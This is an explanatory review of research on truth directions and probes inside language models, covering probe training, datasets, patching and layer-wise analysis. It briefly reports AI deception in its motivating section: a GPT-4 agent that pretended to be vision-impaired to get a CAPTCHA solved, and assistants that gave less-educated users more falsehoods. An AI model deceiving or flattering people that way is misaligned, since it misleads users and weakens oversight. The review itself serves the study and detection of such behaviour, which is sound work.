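# Internal representations of truth and falsehood in language models

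## What it means for a language model to represent truth

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next piece of a text. While it processes a sentence, it computes many thousands of intermediate numbers, and in many models these numbers differ in a regular way between true and false sentences. Researchers then say that the model represents truth, meaning only that a person with access to the numbers can tell whether the sentence is true, well above chance and sometimes almost without error. They usually do this with a probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict "true" or "false" from these numbers. It takes further argument to establish whether such a representation counts as a belief.

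Asking a model what is true would be easier than examining its internal representations, but its answers are unreliable. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) cites two cases. Ethan Perez and colleagues found that AI assistants produced more falsehoods when the prompt contained the biography of a less-educated user. OpenAI described an agent built on GPT-4 that got a person to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to be vision-impaired, after writing in its scratchpad that it should not reveal it was a robot. The scratchpad exposed the agent's falsehood, but falsehoods that vary with the user's education may leave no such trace in the text, so a signal inside the model would be useful for detecting them.

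### From a sentence to a vector

Most current language models are transformers, a network design that processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. The sentence "The city of Paris is in France." has eight tokens if each word and the full stop count as one token each. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the same throughout the model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) focuses on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in which each vector has 4,096 entries.

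The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this model. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and both add their output to the vector already there. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update for one token, leaving out some technical components, as

*h*(*l*) = *h*(*l* − 1) + *a*(*l*) + *f*(*l*)

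where *h*(*l*) is the token's vector after layer *l*, *a*(*l*) is the attention output and *f*(*l*) the feed-forward output. The running total is the residual stream, the term that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, preferred to the older "embedding". Because layers add rather than overwrite, information from an early layer stays in the stream until some later layer cancels it. An activation, in what follows, is the vector at one token after one layer. The Paris sentence produces 8 × 32 = 256 of them.

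The feed-forward part works on each token separately. Only attention moves information between tokens, and only forwards. As *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains, each position draws on itself and the positions before it. The activation over "Paris" therefore cannot depend on "France", which comes later, but the activation over the full stop can depend on the whole sentence. After the last layer, the model converts each vector into probabilities for the next token, so it uses the full stop's vector to predict what follows the sentence, without having been asked whether the sentence is true.

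Most of the studies that follow look for truth at this last token, and Marks and Tegmark gave a further reason to do so. In LLaMA-2, a family of open models from 2023, they copied activations from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one. The activations over the statement's last word and its full stop were among those that shifted the model's answer between "TRUE" and "FALSE". Marks and Tegmark preferred the full stop because activations over the last word sometimes grouped by the word itself, with statements ending in "China" clustering together whether or not they were true. Models don't always gather a sentence's information at the punctuation, though. In the largest LLaMA-2 model, they saw this for statements about cities but not for statements about Spanish words.

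### A direction and a score

An activation with 4,096 entries is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction in that space is another vector of the same length, and the projection of the activation onto it measures how far along the direction the point lies. Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products gives the projection. In two dimensions, with the direction (0.6, 0.8), the activation (2, 1) has a projection of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, and the activation (1, −2) has a projection of 0.6 − 1.6 = −1.0. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a furriness direction, where a large projection means that the layer represents the input as strongly involving fur. Along a truth direction, true and false statements lie towards opposite ends.

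There is little reason to expect a model to represent truth in one of the vector's 4,096 entries rather than along some other direction, because the individual entries have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behavior.

The linear representation hypothesis is the general idea that networks encode features of their input as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that "feature" has no settled definition and takes it to cover any concept or relation that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside a model. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) distinguishes three senses of "linear": a simple classifier can read the concept from the activations, adding a vector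 to the activations can steer the output, and each activation is a sum of such directions. One of these can hold without the others. For example, a probe that sorts true statements from false ones shows that truth can be read from the activations, but doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

Poulis and colleagues compute the score from the activation over the last token at a given layer. They subtract the average activation of the training statements and project the result onto a vector *w* that the probe has learned. A logistic function then converts the projection to a probability between 0 and 1. They call *w* the truth direction at that layer. Each layer gets its own probe, so the direction can differ between layers.

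Most papers judge a set of scores by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. Suppose three true statements score 2.0, 1.1 and 0.3, and three false ones score 0.7, −0.4 and −1.0. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value near 0 means the direction separates the statements well but gives the false ones higher scores. Poulis and colleagues found this when they trained probes on plain statements, at layers 4 to 10, and tested them on statements containing "not".

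AUROC needs no cut-off between "true" and "false", which makes it convenient but also makes results look a little better than they are. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a truth direction on Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and applied it inside 15 models to 200 statements not used in the fit. The median AUROC was 0.96, but at a cut-off that let through only 1% of the false statements, the direction recognised a median of half of the true ones. This limitation hardly matters for comparing layers or methods, but it matters a good deal for flagging individual falsehoods.

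### Statement truth, answer correctness and honesty

Marks and Tegmark restrict "truth" to the truth or falsehood of a declarative factual statement. "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" has a truth value, whereas a question followed by a one-word answer ("What country is Paris in? France") does not. They also set aside deception, such as an insincere "I like that plan", and compliance with instructions. One of their examples shows why these distinctions matter. A user writes "Answer this question incorrectly: what country is Paris in?" and the text continues "Paris is in Egypt." The statement is false and the answer is factually wrong, but it follows the instruction and is hardly dishonest, since the user asked for a wrong answer.

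Statement truth is whether a sentence given to the model is true. Answer correctness is whether the model's own answer is right. Honesty is whether the model's assertions match what it represents as true, so a misinformed model can be honest and wrong. The literature does not always distinguish these properties. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) is about picking correct answers but cites research on truth and on honesty together as its background. Poulis and colleagues distinguish the truth of inputs from the correctness of outputs, but they use "truthfulness" and "correctness" interchangeably for the truth of inputs. A claim that models "know when they are wrong" could therefore be about any of these properties, depending on which one the labels recorded.

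*Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters answer questions in mathematics, science and trivia, then showed each model its own answer and asked, "Is the proposed answer correct?" A direction fitted at the end of the answer, before that question appeared, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.741. After the question, the AUROC was 0.812. Part of the signal was therefore present unprompted, and part arose only once the prompt called for a judgment, which a plain statement about Paris does not do. Authorship mattered less, since a direction fitted on a model's own answers worked almost equally well on another model's answers to the same questions. This suggests that the task in the prompt may account for more of the difference between these studies than who wrote the text.

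In the same experiments, the models' activations tracked correctness better than their replies did when Jang and colleagues changed the instruction so that the model had to reply "False" if the answer was correct. The replies barely tracked correctness, with an AUROC of 0.593, and the original direction did only somewhat better, at 0.665. Removing the components of that direction that vary with the wording of the instruction raised its AUROC to 0.787. The models had apparently assessed the answers about as well as before but had trouble reporting their assessments as instructed. The 0.665 result also matters because it shows that a probe can fail for the same reason as the reply, so examining activations does not guarantee a more accurate result.

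### The shared statement sets

Research on whether models represent the truth of statements relies heavily on a collection of statements that Marks and Tegmark built from fixed templates, using facts their models were very likely to know.

| Set | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| `cities` | The city of Baghdad is in China. | false |
| `neg_cities` | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | true |
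| `sp_en_trans` | The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'. | false |
| `neg_sp_en_trans` | The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'. | true |
| `larger_than` | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. | false |
| `smaller_than` | Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-four. | true |
| `cities_cities_conj` | It is the case both that the city of Paris is in France and that the city of Baghdad is in China. | false |
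| `cities_cities_disj` | It is the case either that the city of Paris is in France or that the city of Baghdad is in China. | true |

The construction guards against several shortcuts. Each city appears in one true and one false statement, and the false countries follow the same frequencies as the true ones, so an ending such as "China" does not favour either label. Each part of a conjunction is true with probability 1/√2 (about 0.71), and each part of a disjunction with probability 1 − 1/√2 (about 0.29), so that both kinds of statement are true half the time. Marks and Tegmark added three messier sets from earlier work, on companies, common claims and assorted facts. One of the statements labelled "true" in these sets is "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable."

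Two of the clean sets, `larger_than` and `smaller_than`, still have a weakness. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers only on the letter and word sequences of each statement, without a language model. They did no better than chance on `cities` and its negations, but reached accuracies of 0.99 on `larger_than` and 0.97 on `smaller_than`. The numbers in these two sets run from fifty-one to ninety-nine, so a statement that opens with "Ninety-eight is larger than" is nearly always true. We therefore learn almost nothing about the model from a probe that scores 0.99 on `larger_than`.

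The usual remedy is to test transfer by evaluating a probe on a kind of data that was not in its training set, where the old shortcuts should no longer help. Garg's wording classifier, trained on the two number sets and tested on the Spanish translations, fell to an accuracy of 0.49, while Marks and Tegmark's probes reached 0.97 on the same transfer in both the 13- and the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Number words have no bearing on what 'silla' means, so something more abstract must carry over. Transfer was much worse when training on `larger_than` alone and testing on `smaller_than`. The wording classifier got every statement wrong, because a large first number signals truth in the first set and falsehood in the second. The probe's accuracy was 0.07 on the 13-billion model and 0.55 on the 70-billion model.

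Results also depend on which version of a model researchers study. A base model is trained only to predict text, and post-training then tunes the same network to follow instructions and please users. Poulis and colleagues chose post-trained versions because they wanted to ask the models to assess statements, and a base model is less likely to follow the prompt.

The first classifiers of this kind date from 2022 and 2023. Collin Burns and colleagues found a direction without truth labels, using the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, while Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier on labelled statements. Within months, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on sentences containing "not", which raised the suspicion that they had learned something that merely accompanies truth. Marks and Tegmark's datasets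 and transfer tests were in part a reply. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, then attributed the problem with negation to two directions, one that points from false to true for all statements and another that reverses when the statement is negative. Researchers now mostly debate how widely these directions apply. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) examines how much of truth a single direction can represent, and Poulis and colleagues find such directions reliable mainly when a model has to recall facts, with failures when it has to count or carry intermediate results.

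## How a truth probe is trained and what its score shows

To train a truth probe, researchers run labelled statements through a model, record one activation for each statement, and fit a direction that separates the true statements from the false ones. The model's weights stay fixed. The researchers then score the probe on statements they did not use to fit it.

### From statements to a score

The statements must have clear labels and be about facts the model had a chance to learn, since a probe cannot recover what the model never learned. Researchers usually include equal numbers of true and false statements, so that guessing gives 50% accuracy.

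The next step is to choose which layer and token to take activations from. Marks and Tegmark based their choice on their patching experiment, and in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 they used the activation over the full stop at layer 15. Researchers more commonly try several layers and keep the best. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tried every fifth layer of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and chose layer 33. They also averaged the activations over all the tokens of a statement, which worked better in their tests than using the last token alone.

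Searching for the best layer inflates the probe's score if the researcher picks the layer by its score on the test statements. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces knowledge from training data to model outputs, avoids this by choosing the layer using a separate development set. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) chooses the layer using the original statements and keeps it when testing altered versions of them.

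The next step is to centre the activations by subtracting their average. This removes whatever all the statements share and puts the boundary between true and false near the origin. A new dataset may have a different average, and recentring on it requires a reasonably balanced batch of true and false statements, which someone checking a single sentence doesn't have.

Testing on held-out statements matters more here than in many other uses of statistics because activations have so many entries. Each activation in Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192, while Ying and colleagues had about 1,200 statements for most of their types of truth. With more entries than statements, some direction will almost always separate the training statements perfectly, even if the labels are random, so a perfect score on the training set is no evidence that a probe can tell true statements from false ones. Marks and Tegmark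 fitted each probe on a random 80% of a dataset and tested it on the other 20%, or on the whole of a different dataset. Ying and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data is the test set once, and averaged the five scores.

### Three ways to fit the direction

Logistic regression is the standard method. For an activation *x*, the probe's output is

*p*(*x*) = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

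and the fit looks for the direction *w* and the offset *b* that minimise the average over the training statements of

−*y* log *p*(*x*) − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*(*x*))

where *y* is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. A true statement adds 0.11 to the total if the probe gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probe gives it 0.1. Researchers usually add a penalty on large values of *w*. Without one, and if the two classes are separable, the direction converges to the one that leaves the widest gap between them.

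The mass-mean probe needs no optimisation. Its direction is the average activation of the true statements minus that of the false ones:

*w* = μ₊ − μ₋

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a method from 1936, corrects this direction for the way activations vary within each class:

*w* = *C*⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here *C* is the covariance matrix of the activations after subtracting each one's class mean, so it describes variation unrelated to the label. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight of directions in which statements with the same label differ a lot.

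Marks and Tegmark proved that logistic regression and LDA find the same direction if the two classes are Gaussian clouds with the same covariance and data are unlimited. The proof rescales the space until both clouds are round. The best direction then runs from one mean to the other, and undoing the rescaling produces the factor *C*⁻¹. They used this factor only when the test statements came from the same dataset as the training statements, and used the plain mean difference otherwise. This makes sense because the variation unrelated to truth may differ between sentences about cities and Spanish translations.

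### When the best classifier misses the truth direction

It is tempting to prefer whichever method classifies best, but Marks and Tegmark describe a situation in which that method finds the wrong direction. A two-dimensional example shows how. Suppose truth moves an activation by +1 or −1 along (1, 0), and an unrelated feature moves it by +3 or −3 along (0.6, 0.8). There are four combinations:

| Label | Unrelated feature | Activation | Projection onto (1, 0) | Projection onto (0.8, −0.6) |
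|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | +3 | (2.8, 2.4) | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| true | −3 | (−0.8, −2.4) | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| false | +3 | (0.8, 2.4) | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| false | −3 | (−2.8, −2.4) | −2.8 | −0.8 |

The true points average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), because the unrelated feature cancels out within each class. The difference between these means is (2, 0), which points exactly along the truth direction. But it is a poor classifier. With a cut-off at zero, it gets two of the four points wrong, and its AUROC is 0.75.

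The direction (0.8, −0.6) classifies all four correctly. It is perpendicular to the unrelated feature, so that feature no longer affects the score. It also leaves the widest possible gap between the classes, so logistic regression converges to it. If every coordinate also has noise with a small variance of 0.01, the LDA direction *C*⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) points along (0.80, −0.60) to two decimals. Yet this direction is about 37 degrees from the one along which truth moves the activations.

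The tilt helps a lie detector that only has to sort statements like these, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to change the represented truth value and nothing else. Adding (2, 0) to the false point (0.8, 2.4) gives (2.8, 2.4), the true point with the same unrelated feature. Moving the false point along the tilted direction to the "true" score requires adding (1.28, −0.96), which gives (2.08, 1.44). No statement in the example produces that activation, which corresponds to a true statement whose unrelated feature has dropped from 3 to 1.8, so the intervention has changed two things. If later layers read truth along (1, 0), the shift in what they read is also only 1.28 instead of 2.

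Two probes can be about equally accurate even when their directions have very different effects on a model's answers. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, Marks and Tegmark shifted the representations of false statements along directions fitted on the `cities` dataset. The mass-mean direction moved the model's answers 77% of the way to those it gave for true statements, while the logistic regression direction moved them only 13% of the way, although the two probes had similar accuracy. The gap was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, where the figures were 58% and 55%.

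### Fitting a direction without labels

All three methods need someone to supply the labels, which is a problem when the aim is to learn what a model knows about questions that people cannot answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, replaced the labels with a logical constraint. In their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), the researcher writes out each yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". One version must be true and the other false, but the researcher does not need to know which.

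The most obvious difference between the two activations is the word at the end. To remove it, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from every "No" version. They then fitted a probe of the same form as in logistic regression. If *p*₁ is its probability for the "Yes" version and *p*₂ for the "No" version, the loss is the average over all pairs of

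[*p*₁ − (1 − *p*₂)]² + min(*p*₁, *p*₂)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 meets that condition, but its second term is 0.25 per pair. If the probe outputs 0 for both versions, the second term is zero but the first is 1. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. To answer a new question, the method averages *p*₁ and 1 − *p*₂, which here gives 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

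The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", because reversing a consistent probe leaves its loss unchanged. When Burns and colleagues evaluated their probes, they chose whichever orientation gave the higher accuracy on each test set, which uses a small amount of label information. They also sketched a way to choose the orientation without labels, using conjunctions.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels, on six models that are now very old. The ten datasets covered sentiment, topics, inference and common sense. The averages exclude one model because its training had included most of the datasets. Across the other five, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after the cut-off was adjusted so that half the answers fell on each side.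 Logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%, so CCS left much of the available information unused.

When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions in front of the prompt, the accuracy of a model called UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the CCS probe rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The unfamiliar format may have caused the model's drop, because they observed similar behaviour when the preceding answers were correct. The result therefore doesn't establish that the probe found correct answers that the model represented internally but did not output.

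Nothing in the loss refers to truth. Any property that one version of each pair has and the other lacks would satisfy it, as long as the property remains after the averages are subtracted. Burns and colleagues argued that few features meet these conditions, and cited transfer as evidence: a probe fitted on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on the other datasets. They also acknowledged that the method only works if the model evaluates the truth of its input, and that it isn't clear when models do so.

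### The first supervised classifier

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used a supervised method. They assembled 6,084 statements on six topics. For five topics, they filled in sentences from tables, pairing statements such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" with versions that used a value from another row. For the sixth, they asked ChatGPT for well-known scientific facts and their opposites, and two people checked the answers.

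Their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. It took the activation over the final token of a statement and gave a probability that the statement was true. They tried five layers in each of two models, OPT-6.7b and LLaMA2-7b. Each time they trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so that the classifier could not simply learn which cities go with which countries. These are the accuracies at the best layer of each model:

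| Held-out topic | OPT-6.7b, layer 20 | LLaMA2-7b, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81% | 92% |
| Inventions | 73% | 89% |
| Chemical elements | 62% | 69% |
| Animals | 61% | 78% |
| Companies | 81% | 87% |
| Scientific facts | 68% | 83% |
| Average | 71% | 83% |

The same classifier averaged only 54% accuracy when given sentence embeddings from BERT, an older language model. OPT-6.7b was also 54% accurate when Azaria and Mitchell asked it directly whether statements were true, with several labelled examples in the prompt. The activations carried more information about truth than the model's answers did.

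A network with three hidden layers might memorise its training data, so Azaria and Mitchell also trained it on shuffled labels. Its training accuracy was 62.5% with the shuffled labels and 86.4% with the real ones. This shows that the classifier had found patterns in the activations, though not necessarily patterns related to truth. The drop from 86.4% in training to 71% on a new topic suggests that some of the patterns were specific to the training topics. Because the classifier was not linear, we can infer little from its success about whether truth lies along a single direction.

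Azaria and Mitchell then tested the classifier on 245 sentences written by OPT-6.7b. It was 60% accurate at layer 20 and 64% at layer 28, the best layer, so a layer chosen on one kind of text may be the wrong one for another. The cut-off also transferred poorly, because the classifier labelled about 70% of these sentences true when fewer than half were. Choosing a new cut-off using some of the sentences raised layer 28's accuracy on the rest to 71%. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler note in *Truth is Universal* that all the training statements were affirmative, which helps to explain the failure on sentences with "not". Researchers still use the design. *LUMOS* applies it to multiple-choice questions by scoring the question together with each option and picking the highest-scoring option.

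### Statements that are neither true nor false

Every method so far assigns each statement to one of two classes. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) object that a model may have no information either way. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but if a model had never encountered Bissau, the label "false" would describe our knowledge and not the model's. The probe's score doesn't show whether the model has that knowledge. Even an output of 0.5 could mean either that the model is uncertain or that the probe cannot separate the classes at that layer.

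Researchers in one study added a third class, "neither", for statements about things that don't exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They built sets of true, false and "neither" statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, and used them on 16 open models of roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their method trains three linear probes, each of which separates one class from the other two, and then converts the three scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

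The method differs from the usual recipe in two other ways. It considers the activations over all tokens and learns which ones carry the signal, but the signal must come from the part that completes the claim ("Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia"). It also uses conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels and guarantees that the set includes the correct one with a chosen probability. The prediction is confident when the set has one label and uncertain when it has several.

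Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad gave the two-way probes a similar way to mark statements as uncertain, but the probes still often classified statements about invented things as confidently true or false. The three-way probe did much better, including on topics outside its training data. Its true and false directions were also not opposites. Opposite directions lie on one line and have an effective rank of 1, a measure of how many dimensions a set of vectors effectively spans. The effective rank was 1.93 for the three-way probe and 1.73 for a simpler three-way classifier that used only the last token.

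A rank near 2 is good evidence that "neither" statements do not lie midway between true and false, but it does not show that separating true from false takes two directions. Suppose true statements sit at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and "neither" statements at (0, 1). The mean of the true statements minus the mean of the other two groups is (1.5, −0.5), and the same calculation for the false statements gives (−1.5, −0.5). These two directions are not opposites, even though true and false statements differ only along the first axis. If the "neither" statements sat at (0, 0) instead, the directions would be exact opposites and the rank would be 1.

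It is also uncertain what the third class represents. Names like Staakess are unfamiliar, and a probe might detect the unfamiliar name rather than the lack of an answer. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that their invented statements need checking against more natural examples of ignorance. Their objection to two-way labels still holds, because a probe with only two outputs cannot indicate that the model has no information.

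### Decodable information and used information

A high score on held-out statements shows that the activations contain information that predicts the label. If the probe is linear, the score also shows that a weighted sum of the activation's entries is enough to extract that information. A weighted sum is too simple to compute which country Riga is in, so the model must have already done most of that computation.

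A probe's high accuracy does not show that the model uses the direction the probe found. Later layers may ignore that direction, or rely on a different one that correlates with it. Ying and colleagues found directions that worked across all the kinds of truth and deception they studied, the first with accuracies between 0.85 and 1.00. They then added one of these general directions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's computation as it processed 1,024 factual questions, and measured how strongly the model preferred the right answer to a wrong one of the same type. The preference fell slightly, by 0.07 in log-probability, whereas directions fitted to single domains raised it by 0.05 on average. The general direction therefore affected the output, but not in the way one would expect if it were the model's own truth signal. Ying and colleagues suggest that it may be a blend of narrower directions, only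 some of which the model uses. The effects are small, and the questions were purely factual, which favours the narrower directions.

A probe can also score low because it missed a direction that exists. Ying and colleagues' probes for ordinary facts did little better than chance on answers that a model had changed to please the user, but a probe they trained on all the domains together did well on every one.

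A high score also doesn't show that the information is about truth. The score may come from wording alone, as in the number comparisons that Garg tested. Better datasets can rule out many other explanations for a high score, but some remain even in the cleanest datasets. Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial facts, and they acknowledge that for such facts "true" and "commonly believed" can't be told apart. A probe that had learned to detect common belief would have scored just as well.

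## Where in the network the truth signal forms and where it is lost

Researchers use activation patching to find the tokens and layers where information about truth affects the output. They run the model on two nearly identical prompts, copy an activation from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes.

### Patching Toronto into Chicago

Marks and Tegmark wrote a prompt with two labelled examples, one true and one false, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". Replacing "Chicago" with "Toronto" makes the last statement true and changes nothing else. They ran the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on the Toronto prompt and stored the activation at every token and layer. Then they ran it on the Chicago prompt many times, each time overwriting one activation with the stored one from the same token and layer, and recorded

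log *P*(TRUE) − log *P*(FALSE)

If this difference rises sharply, the copied activation contained something that moves the answer towards "TRUE". Patches on tokens before the city name have no effect, because the two runs are identical up to that point.

The activations that mattered fell into three groups. The first lies over the city name and probably represents which city it is, so patching there is much like changing the word. The second lies at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers. When Marks and Tegmark applied the model's final decoding step to these activations, the top words were "true", "True" and "TRUE", so the answer is already determined there. The third lies over the last word of the statement and its full stop, and in this model it extends to layer 15.

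Marks and Tegmark hypothesise that this last group stores whether the statement is true. Its activations come at the end of the claim and influence the choice between "TRUE" and "FALSE". Patching alone can't confirm the hypothesis, because the activation over the full stop might only record that the city is Toronto, and later layers might then compare Toronto with Canada. The hypothesis therefore also depends on the probes they trained on these activations, which transferred to other topics. They trained the probes on bare statements, without the labelled examples, so the signal doesn't require a prompt that instructs the model to judge the statement.

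### Simple facts early, counting and arithmetic late

The patching experiments used statements about cities, and other kinds of statement need more computation. Poulis and colleagues ordered nine tasks by how many steps it takes to check a statement, then trained probes for each task at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The last column gives the share of the variation in layer 25 activations that lies along the probe's direction.

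| Task | What the model must do | Example | Share at layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F0 | recall one fact | The city of Paris is in France. | 17.0% |
| F1 | recall one fact and negate it | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | 13.6% |
| F2 | recall two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany (in a longer template) | 29.3% |
| F3 | count over two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. | 3.3% |
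| F4 | count over five cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | 1.1% |
| F5 | count over six cities for two countries | 2 in Germany and 1 in Greece, from a list of six | 1.1% |
| A1 | one arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52. | 1.0% |
| A2 | two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48. | 0.7% |
| A3 | three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13. | 0.5% |

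On held-out statements, the probes for F0 to F3 became almost perfect in the early to middle layers, and the probe for single facts was nearly perfect from layer 4. Arithmetic became separable much later, and at layer 12 the AUROC for a single operation was still only about 0.65. Counting over five or six cities also became separable late, and less completely, with an AUROC of about 0.8 for five cities. Marks and Tegmark saw a milder version of this ordering in LLaMA-2. True and false statements separated quite suddenly in the early-middle layers, but conjunctions separated later than single facts.

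Counting over two cities behaves like recall, probably because the model doesn't have to count. To verify that exactly two of two cities are in France, it is enough to check each city. Poulis and colleagues also tested lists of three and four cities, and nearly all of the drop in performance came at three, where this shortcut stops working.

One likely reason for the delay is that each layer can only build on the results of earlier layers. To check a count, the model has to find each city's country, compare it with the one named, add up the matches and compare the total with the claim, all before the last layer. But the harder statements are also longer, and Poulis and colleagues could not rule out that length contributes to the effect. They also did not test whether the model could answer the counting questions. An AUROC of 0.8 might mean that the model often counts wrongly, or that it counts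 correctly but stores the result in a form that a linear probe at the last token does not detect.

In the early layers, the model may have computed only how closely words like "Paris" and "France" go together, so separability at layer 4 doesn't show that it has worked out whether a statement is true. Probes on these layers give reversed results on sentences with "not", and the direction that holds for both affirmative and negated statements only becomes the stronger one by about layer 16.

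### What attention and the feed-forward part add

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, a preprint by independent researcher Francesco Karim Vicidomini, compares what attention and the feed-forward layers contribute to the truth signal in 14 models from six families. The largest models have about 3 billion parameters, and the main results rest on 250 pairs of statements from a single dataset, many of them about facts the models haven't learned. The results therefore need replication on larger models and other data.

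In each model, truth was easiest to read between a third and two-thirds of the way through the layers. At the best layer, the attention output separated true from false statements better than the feed-forward output did in all 14 models. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, the AUROC was 0.887 for attention and 0.814 for feed-forward. This fits the patching result, since only attention can bring information about the city and the country to the full stop.

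The feed-forward output often separates true and false statements in the wrong direction. Vicidomini measured this by projecting the output onto the truth direction and comparing the averages for true and false statements. When he fitted the direction to activations from just before the feed-forward part acts, the layer 9 feed-forward output in Llama-3.2-3B moved true statements towards the false side, relative to false statements, by 1.43 standard deviations. In his first analysis, the feed-forward output had appeared to point towards truth at the peak and away from it one layer later. He had fitted that direction to activations that already included the feed-forward output, which pulled the direction towards that output, and refitting it changed the sign of the result. Attention outputs in later layers mostly kept pointing towards truth, even when he measured them against directions from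 earlier layers. He also tested two mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward units, and in the larger one the feed-forward output did point towards truth at the peak.

Vicidomini tested whether this opposition causes the decline after the peak by switching off the feed-forward part of the next three layers. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a newly fitted direction had an AUROC of 0.793 on entering these layers and 0.712 on leaving them. Without the feed-forward outputs, the AUROC on leaving was 0.815. Removing these outputs raised the AUROC on leaving in all nine models he tested, by between 0.05 and 0.21.

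The feed-forward part seems to erase only a little of the truth signal directly. Vicidomini removed just the portion of the feed-forward output that lies along the truth direction, in 18 layers across six models. Truth became easier to read in 17 of the 18 cases, but readability rose by only 0.014 on average, while removing a random direction made almost no difference. In three of the models, removing everything except the portion along the truth direction made truth harder to read in later layers, so those layers seem to use the removed material. Most of the decline in readability therefore probably comes from the feed-forward part rewriting the activation for other purposes, perhaps because predicting the next word requires little information about whether the previous sentence was true.

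### False examples and late layers

A model can also output a wrong answer even when its middle layers were leading to a correct one. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, studied this in models that are now old, the newest being LLaMA-2. They gave the models up to 40 examples of a classification task, such as labelling the sentiment of a sentence, with either correct labels or consistently wrong ones. They therefore measured the correctness of answers rather than the truth of statements.

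Halawi and colleagues followed the answer through the network with the logit lens, which applies the model's final decoding step to an activation from an earlier layer. The result is the answer the model would give if it stopped at that layer. They point out that this is a stricter test than a probe because the logit lens uses only directions that the model decodes into words.

Accuracy rose in the same way with correctly and incorrectly labelled examples in the prompt until a certain depth, around layers 13 to 14 in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and then diverged. With incorrect labels, GPT-J averaged 37.4% accuracy over 14 datasets. Switching off everything after layer 16 raised this to 47.7%. Switching off only the attention in those layers gave 47.6%, while switching off only the feed-forward parts gave 38.0%. In this case, attention lowered accuracy by bringing in false information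 from earlier in the prompt. Halawi and colleagues identified five attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) that attended to the wrong labels of similar examples and made the model more likely to repeat them. Removing these heads closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and incorrect examples.

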